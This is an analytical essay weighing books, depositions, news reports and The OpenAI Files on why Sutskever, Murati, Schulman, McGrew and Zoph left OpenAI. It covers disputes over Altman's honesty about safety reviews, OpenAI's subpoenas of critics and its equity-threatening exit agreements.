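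The third case concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided it could skip the review. She checked with Jason Kwon, the executive Altman was citing, and found that the two men's accounts were "not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Futurism also reports that she testified Altman was wrong about the lawyers' view. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or summarised him carelessly, so the mismatch doesn't prove that he lied. Sutskever, who put the episode in his memo, admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

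Mowshowitz thought skipping the review for this model was not a crazy decision, but he objected to the false statement about the lawyers. He concluded that the directors fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct and that AI safety had little to do with it. That fairly describes the directors' objections, but it separates safety from honesty too neatly. If a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the directors had only the chief executive's word that reviewers had cleared it, whether they could trust him would be a safety question, even if every earlier product had been harmless.

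Hao's Atlantic article, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, reports that Sutskever told three directors he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". Hao's article also reports that he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound safety decisions impossible. So he also wanted OpenAI to make faster progress, which doesn't fit well with a story about cautious people trying to stop ambitious ones. He didn't always side with Toner, either. He testified that her article praising Anthropic was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish, and that at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

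An executive who left because they didn't trust Altman to report safety reviews accurately could honestly give the reason as safety, leadership or personal differences. A farewell note that doesn't mention safety is therefore weak evidence that safety played no part.

### Sutskever's reversal, exit and possible return

Hao and Hagey agree that Sutskever changed sides when the firing threatened to destroy OpenAI, and his deposition fits this. Executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and Toner answered that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". He was also very unhappy about a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The other directors liked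 the proposal much more. He said he had not been worried about losing his equity.

Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman and keep OpenAI intact, but found that he couldn't do both. After Altman returned, Sutskever stayed away from the office until he formally left in May 2024. Hagey writes that he left because he was unwilling to remain under leaders he no longer trusted. When a lawyer asked him under oath why he left, Sutskever gave a different reason, that he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He described the purpose of that company, Safe Superintelligence, as "a new and different kind of research".

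This answer calls for some caution because Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But earlier in the same deposition he had stood by a memo accusing its chief executive of lying, so he wasn't always protecting OpenAI. The research idea was probably a real reason for leaving, but it doesn't explain why he couldn't pursue it at OpenAI, where he was chief scientist and had far more computing power than a new company could offer. Distrust of Altman may be part of the explanation. Rivalry may be too, since Pachocki, whose rise had already unsettled him, succeeded him as chief scientist.

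OpenAI then tried to get Sutskever back, but both books say the attempt failed. Hagey briefly describes Altman's effort to lure him back. Hao describes a company alarmed by falling trust among employees, investors and regulators after the scandal over its exit agreements. According to Hao, Sutskever was willing to consider returning if OpenAI seriously confronted its internal problems, but leadership politics ended the effort within a day.

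If Hao is right that Sutskever would have returned on certain conditions, he had not ruled out working under Altman, and his new research plans had not settled the matter. In her version, he wanted changes in how OpenAI was run. Hagey's version fits more easily with a final decision to leave. Hao gives more detail, but her version reflects badly on OpenAI's leaders, who are both the most likely to dispute it and the best placed to know what happened.

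### Schulman, Murati, McGrew and Zoph

In her chapter "A Formula for Empire", Hao rejects OpenAI's portrayal of the later exits as natural, amicable and well timed. She points out that Sutskever had just started a competitor, Anthropic was winning customers, and Musk's xAI was expanding quickly. Orion, the large model OpenAI was counting on, had fallen short of expectations. It was a bad time for OpenAI to lose its chief technology officer and two research leaders on one day.

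Kahn and colleagues add that OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion, and that the upheaval risked frightening investors. The company still closed a record round soon afterward. Hao is probably right that OpenAI would not have chosen that week, but that only shows what suited OpenAI, and people often resign when it suits them instead. A struggling flagship model and well-funded rivals could be reasons to leave even for someone who liked Altman.

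She gives less evidence about individual motives. She repeats Schulman's stated wish to focus on alignment at Anthropic. Her earlier chapters describe plenty of reasons for Murati to distrust Altman, but those reasons date from 2023. The wiki's summary of Hagey's chapter says only that senior figures who had surrounded Altman were gone or leaving, and does not name Schulman, McGrew or Zoph. So the books explain in detail why two people turned against Altman, but say much less about why the others resigned.

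McGrew does come up in Sutskever's deposition, because the memo recommended that the directors speak to him. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had. The recommendation suggests that McGrew had seen something relevant, but doesn't show what he thought of it. Kahn's sources also said that McGrew was the one who told the Superalignment team no when it asked for more compute, so it would be odd to count his exit as a protest about safety without more evidence.

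Zoph's reported conflict was with Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder who stayed at OpenAI, not with Altman. Zaremba wrote that the two had fought "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". Zoph also led the team that refines models after their main training, and it was still working on o1 after the company had released a preview. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that this work would normally be finished before a release. Zoph may have been annoyed, but none of this shows that annoyance led to the resignation.

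### Did distrust of Altman cause the 2024 exits?

Sutskever and Murati had concluded by late 2023 that Altman misled people. He returned to OpenAI with more power than before, and both of them left within a year, so their distrust of him may have contributed to their departures. The case is fairly strong for Sutskever, because he had tried to have Altman fired and never resumed normal work afterwards.

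Distrust is a weaker explanation for Murati's departure, because she stayed for ten months, during which she presented GPT-4o to the public and oversaw the teams that built o1. If distrust alone had been enough to make her leave, she could have left in the winter, when the directors she had confided in were losing their seats. Something else probably changed by September, although distrust may have made her more willing to go. She may also have stayed out of duty, or to finish what she had started, so the delay doesn't show that Altman had no part in her leaving.

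Kahn and colleagues reported several pressures that had built up by then. Safety teams had begged Murati for more time to test GPT-4o. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move. Many of the teams under her thought o1 wasn't ready, and a source said Altman overruled their objections because he wanted to impress investors. OpenAI disputed many of the article's characterisations, and two members of its board's safety committee said the company had released o1 safely. If the source is right, the dispute over o1 explains the timing of Murati's exit better than the firing does, because o1 came out only 13 days before she resigned.

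Some employees speculated that Altman, in turn, considered Murati disloyal, partly because she had admitted that the board told her about his firing 12 hours before announcing it. Others thought investors disliked having an executive whose loyalty was in doubt. These are guesses by anonymous colleagues. If they are right, Murati might have left because her own position had become difficult, whatever she thought of Altman's honesty.

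One of Murati's grievances had eased when Brockman went on leave in August. Kahn and colleagues' sources said she had spent much of the year calming staff he had upset. One source said Brockman had been "voluntold" to go, which OpenAI denied. Murati's spokesperson ruled out burnout and said that "coming off big wins" she felt it was the right time to step away. This is weak evidence of her reasons, since a departing executive would probably want it said whether or not it was true.

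The chance to start a company explains the timing at least as well. Sutskever had already raised a large sum for his new company, and Murati was reportedly soon seeking money for hers. Starting a company would appeal to someone whether or not they distrusted Altman. A founder's stake could also be worth far more than a salary, though Kahn and colleagues did not report a dispute over pay behind the September exits.

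What these people did next is uncertain evidence of why they left. Schulman and Zoph both joined Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. They may have preferred her leadership to Altman's, or they may have enjoyed working together and wanted to build something new. Zoph reportedly returned to OpenAI in 2026, which makes it less likely that he had a lasting objection to working for Altman. But he could have been glad to leave in 2024 and changed his mind later, or returned because of a good offer or trouble at the startup.

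### The case for ordinary turnover

OpenAI was also changing in ways that would normally lead some of a company's early leaders to leave. It grew from fewer than 800 employees to nearly 1,800 in the ten months after the firing, according to Kahn and colleagues, and many of the new people came from large technology companies or worked in sales and product management. One source noticed fewer conversations about research and more about products. Murati had been there for six years and McGrew for eight. Someone who joins a small research lab may not want to help run a large business, even if the lab's leaders have done nothing wrong.

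Executive turnover at OpenAI remained high long after 2024. Around August 2026, the company lost three people within about a month: Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy; Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer; and Lightcap, its former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* gives several explanations. Simo left after medical leave and remained an adviser. Brockman, who was rebuilding the leadership team, publicly described the changes as a shift in corporate focus, while an anonymous source called them an overdue removal of underperformers. The heads of ethics and safety systems and the chief futurist also left.

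If OpenAI loses senior people at this rate in other years too, the 2024 exits need less special explanation. But Altman was chief executive throughout, so steady departures could also reflect a lasting problem with his leadership. Comparing how long executives stay at similar AI companies, after accounting for how fast each company was growing, would help separate the two explanations.

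## What the OpenAI Files add from public records

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) relies mainly on material that was already public, whereas Hao and Hagey got most of theirs from interviews. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project released it as an interactive website on 18 June 2025. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year. He spent the final month turning it into a report of more than 50 pages, according to Field in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*.

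The publishers wanted to influence OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had capped investors' returns at 100 times their money, and any profits beyond that would go to humanity. It now planned to remove the cap and turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Nolan (2025) explained in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that in May 2025 OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan to make the business independent of the nonprofit. The publishers doubted that the nonprofit would keep enough power under the new plan to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

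The Files cover four areas of concern: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. They don't treat departures as a separate area, and they explain few individual exits. Former employees appear mainly as witnesses to a pattern of broken commitments.

### What the publishers compiled and what they worked out

The OpenAI Files draw on more than 200 sources, including legal complaints, corporate disclosures, open letters, social media posts and news stories, according to the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Nolan notes that news outlets had already reported much of the information. The publishers' own contributions are mostly charts, recommendations and estimates. Field mentions their "best guess" at OpenAI's corporate structure and another at Altman's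 investments, which include companies that do business with OpenAI. These estimates could help readers judge conflicts of interest, but they don't help explain why anyone resigned.

As with the books, there can be fewer witnesses than sources, since an article quoting Leike's thread would add no new testimony. The publishers' website refers to dozens of reports from former employees, while their press release refers to testimonies from dozens of former employees. The press release makes the stronger claim, because a few people could account for dozens of reports.

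Johnston told Field that the work was "an archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions, but its publishers also drew some. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said in the press release that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". A heading on the front page, "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy", repeats a phrase from a New York Times story linked below it. The Times attributed that description to a group of OpenAI insiders, but the heading omits the attribution, which makes an allegation look like an established fact.

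### The three quotations on the front page

The front page quotes critical remarks by Murati, Leike and Sutskever, each below the person's name, job and approximate departure date. Only Leike made his remark on leaving, but the layout suggests that all three did.

| Speaker | Date beside the quotation | When the person said it | Where the publishers found it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | 17 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Leike's own thread | Products taking priority over safety |
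| Murati | 15 May 2025 | 2023 | Hao's Atlantic article | Whether Altman should lead OpenAI to AGI |
| Sutskever | 15 May 2025 | 2023 | Hao's Atlantic article | Whether Altman should control AGI |

Nolan traces Murati's remark, "I don’t feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever's remark about the "button" to the Atlantic article. Slashdot notes that Hao adapted that article from *Empire of AI*. The quotations in the book, the magazine and the Files therefore all come from one journalist's reporting. Hao may well have quoted both people correctly, but the Files provide no separate evidence that she did.

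The front page also links to a Washington Post story from December 2023, which is better support for Hao because it came out well before her book. It reported that senior employees had called Altman psychologically abusive and said he created chaos. Some of them may have talked to Hao later, so even these two accounts may share sources. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation drew on Sutskever's memos, and Murati spoke to the magazine on the record, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

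Neither Murati's remark nor Sutskever's explains why they left. Both remarks date from 2023, and Murati stayed until September 2024. She later testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so her discomfort doesn't show that she wanted him removed in 2023. In his farewell, Sutskever expressed confidence in Altman and the other leaders, but the front page omits this. His private remark was probably more candid, but he made it while deciding whether to remove Altman, not whether to resign.

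### The dispute over the publishers' independence

The publishers say that they had complete editorial independence and received no funding, direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. Their statement doesn't identify who did pay for the work. OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan.

OpenAI later tried to find out more about the Midas Project. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court fight with Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits considered them overly broad and intimidating. Johnston said the Midas Project's subpoena was nearly identical to the one sent to Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, The Decoder reports. He later said that OpenAI had asked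 for "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them", as well as information about contacts with congressional offices and potential investors, according to Futurism.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a way to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Kwon played them down as routine fact-finding. OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, since he was suing it and owned a competitor. Its request for a list of every former employee the group had talked to is harder to justify on those grounds and could discourage people from talking to watchdogs.

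The subpoena shows what OpenAI suspected or wanted to know, not that any competitor had funded the Files. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI in Musk's case against the company, but that verdict doesn't settle who funded the Files. Funding would matter more for what the publishers chose to include than for whether the documents are real, since Leike, for example, wrote his thread himself, whoever paid Johnston to collect it.

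### The exit agreements

The best documented complaint in the Files concerns OpenAI's exit agreements, and the evidence comes from the news site Vox. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published on 17 May 2024, described a contract that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Its non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

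Secrecy agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but threatening to take away equity that someone has already earned is unusual. Business Insider explains that startup employees often accept lower salaries in the hope that their shares will become valuable. An employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

On 22 May, Vox published leaked papers that included the incorporation documents for the company that held employees' equity. Under those documents, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. People usually sign a release to give up legal claims, but this one also contained a promise not to criticise OpenAI. In return, they only kept equity they had already earned. In two cases, OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign.

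When one former employee consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he could keep his equity but would be excluded from future sales if he didn't sign. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depended on occasional sales the company arranged. Excluding someone from those sales could make their equity useless for years, while OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity away.

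Kokotajlo refused to sign. Piper reported that he said publicly that leaving without signing meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who didn't sign, so he may have kept his, but he expected to lose it when he refused. As with Leike's thread, this is good evidence that he meant his criticisms, but not that they were right.

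### What Altman knew and how OpenAI backed down

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would never do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision for cancelling equity. He apologised, but said he "did not know this was happening".

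Documents published four days later made this harder to believe. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and several passages in them gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to accept the release in order to keep their equity, and Lightcap had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

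Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but it doesn't prove that he read every clause or knew staff were using the clauses to pressure people who left. Chief executives sign many papers that lawyers prepare, though these governed a large part of what OpenAI paid its employees. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, the company didn't answer directly. Kwon also told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, so at least some executives knew about the problem before the press reported it.

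After Altman apologised, OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It said it would release former employees from existing clauses, except where the agreement also barred OpenAI from criticising the employee. Sutskever reportedly had such an agreement. The front page of the Files reprints Piper's original description in the present tense, without mentioning that OpenAI had abandoned these terms a year earlier.

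The two books treat the episode differently. Transformer criticises Hagey, mainly over this episode, for giving Altman the last word, and calls Hao "unsparing" in presenting it as another of Altman's lies. According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Hao writes that Altman eventually conceded at a meeting that the problem was broader and older than OpenAI's leaders had first admitted. Some employees then began to wonder whether the directors who fired him had been right.

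Hagey's version seems more critical than Transformer's complaint might suggest. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, she includes Altman's embarrassment but also treats the agreements as a harsh way to manage dissent and a threat to OpenAI's reputation among the researchers it needed to hire. Hao has stronger support for saying that the leadership's first explanation was incomplete. To show that Altman lied, rather than signed something carelessly, she would need evidence of what he knew on 18 May.

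### Who was free to speak

When former employees stayed silent or left with a polite farewell, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were content or afraid of losing money, because people who had signed the exit agreements couldn't say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from May 2024, estimated that the company had kept hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it.

The people who did speak weren't representative either. Kokotajlo was willing to risk a fortune, and someone with a milder complaint would probably have signed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people leave and 40 of them have a serious grievance. Four of the 40 criticise the company in public, and one of the other 60 defends it. A reader who took silence for contentment would conclude that 4% had a grievance, while one who counted only those who spoke would conclude that 80% did. The Files are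 more prone to the second error, because they collect public complaints.

OpenAI's reversal didn't clear this up immediately. The post noted that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. They had ordinary reasons not to announce it, such as wanting to avoid controversy, but suspicious readers could take their silence to mean that OpenAI had released only some of them.

Schulman, Murati, McGrew, Zoph and Brundage all left later that year, after OpenAI said it had removed the clause from its standard papers, so the clause is a poor explanation for their polite farewells. But OpenAI still controlled who could take part in share sales. It said that former employees had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change, but someone with millions of dollars in unsold shares might have avoided criticizing the company in case it did.
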